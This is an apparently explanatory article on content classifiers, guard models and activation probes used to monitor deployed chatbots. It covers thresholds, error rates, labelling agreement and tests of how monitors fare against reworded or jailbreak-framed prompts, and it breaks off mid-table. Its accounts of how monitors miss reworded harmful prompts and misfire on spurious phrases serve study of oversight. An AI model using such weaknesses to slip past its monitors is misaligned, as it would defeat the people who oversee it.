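# Content classifiers as runtime monitors for deployed language models: what they detect and what they miss

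## What a content classifier is and where it sits in a deployed system

A content classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. Companies that run chatbots place classifiers around the large language model that writes the replies. One may check the user's message (the prompt), another the model's reply (the response), and another the whole conversation some time later. Some classifiers return a topic label, such as medicine or elections. Others return a harm label, which marks a text as breaking one of the written rules that make up the policy, such as a ban on threats. A flag is the classifier's decision that an item breaks the policy or needs attention. After a flag, the company's software may withhold the reply, pass the question to a different model, show a helpline number or just record the event.

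The classifier takes no part in the conversation. It is usually a much smaller model than the one it guards, because it has to run on every request without slowing the reply or costing too much.

### From comment sections to chatbots

Content classifiers are older than chatbots. In 2017 a team at Google released Perspective API, which let any website submit a reader's comment and get back a score. Google describes the score as the probability that a comment is toxic, threatening, insulting or off-topic. By 2021 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later built for language model traffic. It runs behind the company's moderation endpoint, which scores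 text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Classifiers trained on public datasets, often short texts from Wikipedia and Twitter, did poorly on OpenAI's much longer production texts, so the team trained on samples of its production traffic. The version described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also accepts images, and OpenAI still refers developers to the 2022 paper for how it collects and labels the data.

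*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave four reasons why the existing tools suited chatbots badly: they did not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the model, they enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could use them only through a paid or limited interface, and they ran on small models. The team, at Meta, instead fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. This model takes the policy as plain text in its input, so an operator can try a new rule by rewriting a paragraph. A language model trained to return harm labels is now called a guard model.

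Perspective API still operates, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as its last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Researchers had come to use its scores for measurement as well as filtering, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure.

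### The path of one message

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous. That person could be a parent holding an open bottle, a nursing student, or someone thinking of suicide.

The classifier first checks the prompt, which often includes more than the new message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its classifiers over everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Text in an attached file can therefore trigger a flag even when the user's own message would not. Coverage differs between systems. OpenAI's check excludes audio, according to its moderation guide. When the model can call outside tools, the check covers what the model sends to a tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description. No classifier's input includes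 the sender's surroundings or state of mind, and the model may not have replied yet, so the label has to rest on the wording and whatever context the company passes along.

If the first check doesn't block the message, the main model generates a reply, which goes through a second check. The two checks can give different results. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is harmless, but a reply that recommends stealing one from the zoo counts as criminal planning. The response classifier also needs the prompt as input, because the same reply can be acceptable after one prompt and a violation after another. Under Llama Guard's policy, once a user has expressed an intent to self-harm, any reply that fails to point to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. The classifier's input does not include what the user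 does after reading the reply.

Many chatbots complicate this second check by displaying a reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the full reply exists, so an application that streams text may already have shown part of the reply before any flag arrives. OpenAI tells developers to look at the result before they show the output. Anthropic's classifiers can interrupt a reply partway through. The text already sent then stays in place, and if the developer has set up a substitute model, that model continues from the break (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). According to OpenAI's help page on additional checks, the company runs a further check on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. This check can delay the reply, which then either continues or is replaced by a notice that the content cannot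 be shown.

The last check comes later, on stored logs. A company can compare many conversations from one account and find a pattern that no single message contains. Human reviewers can read what the live classifiers passed, but they cannot take back a reply that the user has already read. Logs also supply training data for the next classifier. Markov and colleagues drew a random sample of traffic, masked personal details, scored the sample with their latest classifier, and had people label a mixture of items chosen at random, items with high scores, and items with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

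Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not retain their data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional blocking of individual requests from these customers, presumably because little data would remain for a later review.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a number first and a verdict second. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, a yes or no for each category, and one overall flag. The score expresses confidence that the content belongs in the category. A violence score of 0.9 therefore means that the classifier is surer than it would be at 0.6, and the text need not be any more violent. OpenAI's own example is a still from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence although nobody is in danger from it. Llama Guard gets its score in another way: the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first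 word, and the probability of that word serves as the score. To compare tools with different categories, Inan and colleagues reduced each tool's output to one number by taking the highest category score,

$$\hat{y} = \max_{c}\, \hat{y}_c,$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the score for category $c$. On this rule, an item that scores high in any category counts as flagged.

The threshold is the score above which the system flags an item. Whoever sets it has to trade one kind of error against another, because a lower threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. The right threshold can also change over time. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores when it upgrades the underlying model.

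The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 conversations, and they assume that careful human reviewers have settled which conversations really break the policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
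- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that it does not flag: 10 of 50, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall.
- The false-alarm rate, also known as the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags: 38 of 950, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful: 40 of 78, or about 51%.

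The false-alarm rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. In this table the classifier flags only 4% of harmless conversations, but nearly half of its flags are mistakes because harmless conversations are so much more numerous. Accuracy is also misleading here. The classifier gets 952 of the 1,000 conversations right, or 95.2%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 95.0%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators, because the abundance of harmless text could make overall agreement arbitrarily high. They instead checked a small sample from each category, made up of ten items that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%.

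Real harm is also much rarer than 5% in the traffic they sampled, with self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, which lowers precision further. The ten misses are the hardest number in the table to obtain. A company can count its flags automatically, but it learns about misses only if somebody reads conversations the classifier let through or a user or outsider reports one.

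### What a flag sets off

How many errors a company can put up with depends on what the flag triggers.

A false alarm does the most harm when the system responds by blocking, because the user gets nothing except, in most chatbots, a canned apology. Anthropic completely blocks attempts to extract its models' internal reasoning. A wrong block can also cost money. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, but only in the categories where its false-alarm rates are lowest as of September 2026.

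Switching to a weaker model burdens the user less than blocking does, because the user still gets an answer, so a company can use a much broader classifier. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions going to a less capable model, knowing that most of the people affected would be asking about ordinary things. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier had a deliberate safety margin, so it also caught some requests that were very likely benign. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed this margin, and the number of biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its own testing. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss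 rate, so it is unclear whether more harmful requests now get past the classifier. A missed request is as dangerous under switching as under blocking, because the strong model receives it either way.

There is even more reason to flag uncertain cases when the system responds by showing a helpline. Anthropic's account of how Claude handles emotional support describes a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis contacts. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide, but the banner only briefly distracts a novelist, whereas a person in crisis who doesn't see it may miss a route to help. For the paracetamol question, showing a helpline is a sensible response to a weak signal, but blocking the question on the same signal would leave the parent with the open bottle without an answer.

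A warning falls between a banner and a block in severity. It doesn't by itself interrupt the conversation, but it can feel like an accusation. OpenAI notifies some users that their conversations have several flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk, and adds that this notice alone does not mean it has found a violation.

Human review lets a person overrule the classifier before anything serious happens, but it takes staff time and means that a stranger reads the conversation. Precision matters most here, because reviewers who spend most of their time on false alarms have less time for real cases. When a Claude.ai user states an age under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account only after confirming that it belongs to a minor. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a business customer's whole organisation if its suspicious cybersecurity traffic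 passes OpenAI's thresholds and the customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier. If the users have identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

A system can tolerate the most false alarms when it only logs flags, because the user notices nothing. But the false alarms stay in the log, and they matter if someone uses the number of flags as a measurement.

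### Refusals and tests before release

A chatbot can also decline a request without a classifier, because developers train the main model to refuse certain requests in its own reply. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* distinguishes the two mechanisms. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and separately runs automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When a program calls Fable 5, a classifier block and the model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", and a developer has to check another field, which can be empty, to find out which classifier fired. A model that declines to explain a method of self-harm also has to mention self-harm, and OpenAI warns that a classifier can flag such a reply.

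Tests before release measure the model's own replies. Evaluators send it prompts they have written or selected and grade the replies against a standard set in advance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. Anthropic chose the scenarios and ran them without the standing instructions that the model receives on Claude.ai. The classifier behind the crisis banner works on live conversations that nobody has graded, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it in the same account. The model's test scores therefore don't show whether the banner appears for the right people.

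## Topic labels and harm labels

A topic label covers only the subject of a text, and a harm label covers only whether the text breaches a particular policy. The user's intent, the quality of the chatbot's answer and the consequences can each change while both labels stay the same. Yet people tend to take a flag as evidence that the user meant harm, and a lack of flags as evidence that the chatbot answered well or that nobody got hurt.

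### Four messages about paracetamol

Suppose a company's policy forbids requests for help with hurting someone, and four invented people write to its chatbot about paracetamol.

| Sender | Message | Topic | Breaks the rule? | Means harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent | "How much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult?" | Medicine | No | No |
| A careful poisoner | "How much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult?" | Medicine | No | Yes |
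| A careless poisoner | "How much paracetamol in my brother's dinner would kill him?" | Medicine | Yes | Yes |
| A novelist who forgets to mention the novel | "How much paracetamol in my brother's dinner would kill him?" | Medicine | Yes | No |

A perfect topic classifier labels all four messages as medicine, so it can't pick out the two that break the rule. Any other topic can also include rule-breaking messages, such as a threat to burn down a neighbour's house over a fence.

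The parent and the careful poisoner use the same words, so a classifier that reads only the message has to give them the same label. The policy forbids certain requests, and this isn't one of them, so the classifier applies the policy correctly when it lets the careful poisoner through, as it does when it flags the novelist. Earlier messages can separate such cases if they contain some evidence of what the sender wants, but a careful poisoner won't supply any. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) concede in *Clio* that the system Anthropic uses to analyse Claude conversations in bulk cannot determine what a user intends, and may miss misuse when the user's real aim differs from the stated one.

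When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it moved away from a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent and focused on whether the output was safe. OpenAI reasoned that a question about biology or cybersecurity can have a safe general answer, but a sufficiently detailed answer to it could help an attacker.

Labels on replies have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot tells the parent a dose ten times too high. The reply is about medicine and doesn't break the rule, so it gets the same labels as a correct reply. Whether the mistake hurts anybody depends on what the parent does next, such as checking the packet. The careless poisoner might be refused an answer and then find it in a library. Tamkin and colleagues' system covers only the conversations, so it cannot show what people do afterwards.

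Topic and harm are partly correlated in real text. In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022) collected posts from Pleroma, a Twitter-like network of independently run servers. They scored the posts with Perspective API, counted any score above 0.5 as toxic, and used a topic model to sort about 1.4 million posts into 13 topics. By this measure, 46% of posts about human rights (mostly arguments about gender) were toxic, compared with 31% of posts about politics, 13% of posts about computers and games, and 3% of posts in the topic of pornography and similar material. Topic was still an imperfect guide to toxicity, since more than half the posts in the topic that consisted of swearing were not toxic.

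### The policy behind a harm label

Checking a harm label requires knowing which policy it refers to, and policies differ widely. OpenAI's moderation endpoint originally had five categories, such as hate and self-harm, and the newer version adds one for advice on illicit acts. Llama Guard's original policy has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Anthropic's usage policy, as Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, also banned political campaigning. A request for a leaflet praising a candidate for mayor would therefore have broken Anthropic's rules, but it fits no category on the other two lists. Those two lists also have no category for factual errors, so the incorrect paracetamol figure breaks no rule on them.

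*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard systems against rules taken from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, such as finance, law, education and human resources. OpenAI's older text-only endpoint caught none of the violations in finance or law. The newer one caught 9% in finance and 5% in law, while Granite Guardian, a small guard model from IBM, caught 86% and 74%. OpenAI's policy has no category for insider trading or forged court documents as such, so these results don't show that its tool enforces that policy badly. But a bank that installed the tool and saw no flags would learn very little about whether its chatbot followed the bank's rules. Missing categories are one of the main reasons harmful conversations go unflagged.

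Categories with the same name may not cover the same content. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation means something different on a social network than in a personnel department.

Some rules depend on facts that no single text contains. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, in which users asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one subject. None of the conversations broke the usage policy on its own, so a harm label on any one of them would have been wrong. But the accounts turned out to be working together, which the policy forbids, and Anthropic removed them.

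Communities can also disagree openly about the rules. On one adult-themed Pleroma server, Perspective rated 81% of posts as toxic, largely because people there talk about sex, which the server's administrator presumably allows. Zia and colleagues tested the effect of such differences. They trained a small classifier for each server on Perspective's labels, then relabelled every post on the server's most popular topic as harmless and trained again. Performance fell by 4.7% on average, compared with 11.9% when they instead flipped a quarter of all labels at random. They attribute the smaller drop to the consistency of the relabelling, since a classifier can learn an unusual rule if the labels always follow it. That is plausible, but on most servers only 7–23% of posts were toxic to begin with, so the relabelling must have changed far fewer labels than the random flipping did.

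### Who makes the labels, and how to measure agreement

A trained classifier learns its policy from labelled examples. For Perspective, three to ten crowd workers judged each training comment, and the score estimates the fraction of people who would call a comment toxic. Kang and colleagues instead took their test labels from the instructions used to generate the text. They gave language models with weak safety training a rule and had them write text that broke it, then had a model rewrite the text to comply with the rule while staying on the same topic. Each label is correct only if the model followed its instruction. The pairs also expose guard systems that respond only to topic, because such a system will misclassify one text in each pair.

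Where people do the labelling, the abundance of harmless text inflates the raw agreement between them, just as it inflates a classifier's accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

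Zia and colleagues provide an extreme case. Pleroma lets authors attach a content warning to their own posts, and authors did so for 5.4% of them. Perspective rated 12.15% as toxic. If both rates apply to the same posts, chance alone produces agreement on

$$p_e = 0.054 \times 0.1215 + 0.946 \times 0.8785 \approx 0.84,$$

or 84% of posts. The kappa that Zia and colleagues report is 0.01, which corresponds to an actual agreement only slightly above 84%. Put another way, about 14 in every 100 posts with a warning were toxic, compared with 12 in every 100 posts overall. The warnings carried almost no information about toxicity.

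The authors and the classifier may both have labelled well, since they were labelling different things. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Authors put warnings on links to news about war, which can upset a reader without being rude to anyone. Both labels could be described as "sensitive content", so a platform short of training data might well use one in place of the other. Zia and colleagues tried this, and classifiers trained on the warnings did poorly on most servers, which they attribute partly to authors' differing ideas of what is sensitive.

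### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study in topic labelling. It covers one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. Software removed personal details, and nobody on the team read any of the messages. GPT-5-mini classified each message into one of 24 categories, which the team grouped into seven topics. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because the topic of a message like "10 more" is clear only if one knows that the user had just asked for outings to take with teenagers.

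The "topics" in this study are mostly kinds of help. A question about the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon counts as Seeking Information and a request for a personal training plan counts as Practical Guidance, though both are about running. There is no topic for medicine, so the parent's question about paracetamol could go under Seeking Information, as a factual question, or under Practical Guidance, which includes health. The seven shares therefore don't show how often people ask ChatGPT about medicines.

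To check the labels, Chatterji and colleagues had three annotators label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The table gives the kappas, and its right-hand column compares the model with the label most annotators chose.

| What the label describes | Two annotators | Model and most common human label |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
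| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Most of the confusion over topics was between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, and the model assigned Practical Guidance more often than people did. These are two of the three biggest topics in the study, at about 24% and 29% of messages. A sample of a million messages makes those shares look precise, but a larger sample doesn't correct the model's bias towards one category.

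Chatterji and colleagues describe "asking, doing or expressing" as a measure of user intent, meaning the kind of output the user wants, whether information, a finished piece of work, or neither. Both poisoners count as asking. The intent that matters for safety is what the user plans to do with the answer, and the decent kappa in this row is no evidence that a model can detect that. The team says that many of its categories concern the user's intention, which it never observes, so the labels are the best guess a human reader would make.

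Agreement was lowest on quality, which here means whether the user seemed satisfied, not whether the answer was good. The annotators guessed this from the user's messages before and after the chatbot's reply. They didn't see the reply itself, because replies are long and judging them can take an expert. If a parent thanked the chatbot for a wrong dose, they would probably label the interaction "good". The team kept this classifier, arguing that the low kappa mainly reflects how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. They also compared its labels with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users leave. The label was usually "good" after a thumbs-up, but after a thumbs-down it was about as likely to be "good" as "bad".

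### Accuracy when people disagree

In the top three rows of the table, the model agrees with the annotators' most common label more closely than two annotators agree with each other. A model that labels no better than a person would show the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that the model labels better than a person.

Take a yes-or-no label and three annotators, each of whom is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Their majority vote is right more often than any one of them:

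$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Now add a model that is also right 80% of the time. It agrees with the majority vote with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.74.$$

So it agrees with the vote 74% of the time, while two people agree with each other 68% of the time, only because the vote averages out some of the human mistakes. Chatterji and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which they count the model as one more annotator and compute Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups. Including the model changes kappa from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic and from 0.13 to 0.10 for quality, so the model disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other.

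This arithmetic depends on each message having a correct label, which may not be the case. If six in ten people would call a comment toxic, a Perspective score of 0.6 is exactly right as an estimate of opinion. If that score becomes a verdict of "toxic", four in ten people will disagree with it, however good the classifier is. Accuracy could then mean matching the majority or matching the spread of opinion. A company enforcing its own policy may instead want the classifier to match the rulings of the people who wrote the policy, and crowd workers' votes are only a rough guide to those rulings.

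Some disagreement between annotators comes from overlapping categories and matters little. Chatterji and colleagues also had two annotators sort 100 messages into 332 work activities from an official American database of occupations, and the annotators' kappa was below 0.4. One might label a request for a short story as developing artistic content, and the other as writing material for artistic purposes. Merging those two categories would remove the disagreement, but merging categories wouldn't help annotators agree on a joke that half its readers find insulting.

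### Clio and Insights

Anthropic's Clio derives topics from the conversations themselves instead of using a fixed list. Claude answers a question about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers close together, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups them. Claude then titles and summarizes each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a million Claude.ai conversations, the largest broad heading was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations.

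The team checked most stages by hand. Reviewers read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries were mostly of long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in their group. The team also ran all of Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it had chosen in advance, and Clio put 94% under the right one of 20 headings. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Claude both wrote and sorted the artificial conversations, and real users' conversations are probably less orderly.

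Clio can also produce something close to a harm label. Claude and the reviewers each rated the 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.84, so they put the conversations in much the same order, but this doesn't show whether Claude's ratings were consistently too high or too low. Half the conversations had already been flagged, so the sample also contained many more pairs that were easy to rank than ordinary traffic does.

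In 2026 Anthropic opened the tool, now called Insights, to outsiders. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations per group (Anthropic, 2026). The system tallies multiple-choice and numerical answers and clusters the open-ended ones. Researchers receive only the totals and cluster descriptions. Nobody can go back and read the conversations, so a badly worded question can misplace them without anyone noticing. The groups tried their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

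Many of the new questions went well beyond topic, such as whether Claude pushed back or how the user felt. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the high accuracy figures from 2024 don't apply to these questions, because the original checks covered only questions about topic. METR was able to compare one such judgement, Claude's estimates of how long a task would take, with the times developers had needed in an earlier study, and found that the two correlated. No comparable outside record exists for most questions about feelings or behaviour.

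The appendix also warns about questions that require an answer for every conversation. If asked for each user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one even for someone who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps inferring that they prefer sedentary activities. It will also report faults in conversations where nothing went wrong if asked what went wrong in each one. Cluster titles can exaggerate further because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, and to use classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is.

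## How a classifier judges a conversation in real time

The content classifiers that use the least compute do a few thousand multiplications per message. Those that use the most run a second language model over the whole conversation, which can raise a company's computing costs by about a quarter.

### Small text classifiers

The simplest classifiers work on word counts. Software splits a message into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and gives each of these terms a weight:

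$$x_i = \text{tf}_i \times \log\frac{N}{n_i}$$

Here $\text{tf}_i$ is how often term $i$ occurs in the message, $N$ is the number of messages in the training data, and $n_i$ is how many of them contain the term. Common words such as "the" therefore count for almost nothing. The scheme is called TF-IDF. The classifier then adds up the terms separately for each category $c$:

$$s_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

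Training sets the numbers $w_{c,i}$ and $b_c$, and the function $\sigma$ turns any sum into a score between 0 and 1. The scores for different categories don't have to add up to 1, since a text can be both hateful and violent. Adding a category requires computing one more sum.

The pair "kill him" would raise the violence score both in the careless poisoner's question about his brother's dinner and in "this joke will kill him", because the classifier records word order only within neighbouring pairs. A common improvement is to have a small neural network first convert the message into a few hundred numbers, called a sentence embedding, much as Clio does before it groups conversations. The same formula then runs on those numbers. The network does most of the computation, but it runs only once per message, however many categories there are.

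Word-count and embedding classifiers both do very well on text similar to their training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, the word-count classifier scored 0.96–0.98 and the embedding classifiers 0.98–0.99. When harmful prompts were reworded to look innocent and harmless ones to look harmful, the word-count classifier fell to 0.75 and the simpler embedding classifier to 0.79.

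### Guard models and the verdict token

A guard model has far more knowledge of language to draw on. Its input is a single text made up of instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after one pass over the input the guard model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software looks up only "safe" and "unsafe" and normalises:

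$$p = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

If "unsafe" has probability 0.30 and "safe" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score $p$ is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33. Mishra and colleagues scored Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, by $\log P(\text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{safe})$. This difference is the log-odds of $p$, so it ranks prompts in the same order, and a threshold of 0 on the log-odds is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on $p$. The operator lets the model write a few more tokens to learn which category a text falls under.

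As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. A guard model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 trillion operations for a 1,000-token conversation. That adds 11% to the computation needed to process the text if the chatbot has 70 billion parameters, and 100% if the chatbot is the same size as the guard. Stopping the guard after one output token saves time, because models generate text much more slowly than they process it.

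Judging by a single token also has a drawback in training. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that because a guard model learns to predict only the verdict, it can rely on any feature that happens to separate safe from unsafe examples, without using the rest of the text. They revealed prompts to several guard models a little at a time and tracked $p$. In one harmless prompt, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it. The guard models built on ordinary left-to-right language models also gave very confident verdicts as soon as such a phrase appeared, even when it meant nothing. The researchers chose these prompts to show the fault, so the results don't show how common it is.

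Their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label explains the text. The software hides some of the words, has the model restore them once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe, and computes

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive $s$ means that the text looks more like unsafe text. Every word now contributes to the score. When the model judges a reply, it keeps the user's prompt in view but scores only the words of the reply, so an alarming prompt has less influence on the verdict. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba. This error is the average gap between the classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right, measured across groups of items with similar confidence, so the stated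 confidence was off by about 9 points instead of 14. The method needs more computation, because $K$ random choices of which words to hide and two labels to compare require $2K$ passes over the text, while a verdict token requires one.

### Policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard took its list of categories as plain-text input, and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard takes the whole policy as text with each request. The software puts the policy before the message, and the model processes both and returns a verdict.

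Reading the policy every time takes a lot of computation. With a 2,000-token policy and a 100-token message, the policy makes up 95% of what the model reads. Caching avoids most of this work. As a language model processes a token, it produces intermediate results that all later tokens draw on, and it can keep these in memory in a key-value cache. If the policy always comes first and never changes, the model has to process it only once. *System X* (2026) reports the time saved in small language models that make a decision about a prompt and then write a reply from the same cache. Compared with reading the prompt again, this saved 178 milliseconds (17%) with a 367-token prompt and 2,279 milliseconds (39%) with a 4,161-token prompt. The output was the same because the cache holds exactly what a second reading would have produced.

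Some classifiers write out how the policy applies before they give a verdict. Caching can't speed this up, because the reasoning is new for every message. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning take four seconds, which is far too long to delay every reply. Such classifiers are better suited to checking doubtful cases or reviewing logs.

The written rule can also be much shorter than a policy. Mishra and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial service from TypeSafe that checks a prompt against a written definition of harm and returns a probability. On the same reworded prompts, it did better than the chatbots' own refusals. But every check requires a call to an outside company, and customers can't inspect the model's size, its training data or how the company calibrated it.

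### Judging a reply as it is written

A guard model that runs only on the complete reply is of limited use to a chatbot that displays its text word by word. The guard could be rerun every few words, but it would have to reread the reply from the start each time. For a 500-token reply, it would read 125,250 tokens in total if run after every token, or 2,750 if run every 50 tokens. A streaming classifier, such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, judges the reply token by token, so it can stop the reply before the user sees the harmful part. If it keeps its cache from one token to the next, it processes each token only once, for a total of 500.

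A streaming classifier has to judge sentences before they are finished. A reply that starts "Taking twenty tablets at once is" might continue "an emergency, so call an ambulance". In Lek and colleagues' experiment, guard models jumped to high confidence in the middle of a prompt, before the words that would have clarified its meaning. A classifier that gives its result at the end can recover from such a jump, but a streaming classifier that can interrupt may already have cut off the reply.

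Each token is also another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that a classifier wrongly crosses its threshold on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, and that the software stops the reply at the first crossing. Over 500 tokens the probability of a wrong stop is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.049,$$

or about one reply in 20. In practice the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so the true figure would be lower. An operator can reduce it further by requiring several high scores in a row, at the cost of letting a few more words of a harmful reply through. Or the software can hold back the last 20 tokens before displaying them, which at 50 tokens a second delays the text by 0.4 seconds.

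### Probes

All these classifiers read the conversation separately, although the chatbot has already processed it. At every token and in every layer of its network, the chatbot computes a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list $h$ as its input. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

a few thousand multiplications, with weights that come from labelled examples. The extra cost is negligible beside the billions of operations per token in the chatbot itself, and the score is ready before the first word of the reply. Only somebody with access to the inside of the model can use a probe, and each new model needs a new one.

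Monitors that read a model's activations need little compute, and researchers have hoped that the activations might also show that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness clearest at the last token of the user's request and refusal clearest at the last token before the reply. They used this idea to build Latent Guard, a monitor that averages the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones separately, then scores a new request by which average its activations are closer to.

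Mishra and colleagues tested whether such monitors catch what the model itself lets through. They took 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, and built 38 versions of probes and Latent Guard-style monitors, half at each of the two positions. They tested these on 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones. Some of the harmful prompts used slang or misspellings, some included an argument that made the request sound legitimate, and some used the elaborate framing of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The harmless prompts had either the same kind of framing or one or two violent-sounding words.

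The team set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. With false-alarm rates matched, the monitors can be compared directly on the share of harmful prompts they catch. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The probes and small text classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, while Latent Guard used about 100 of each, as in its original recipe.

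| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
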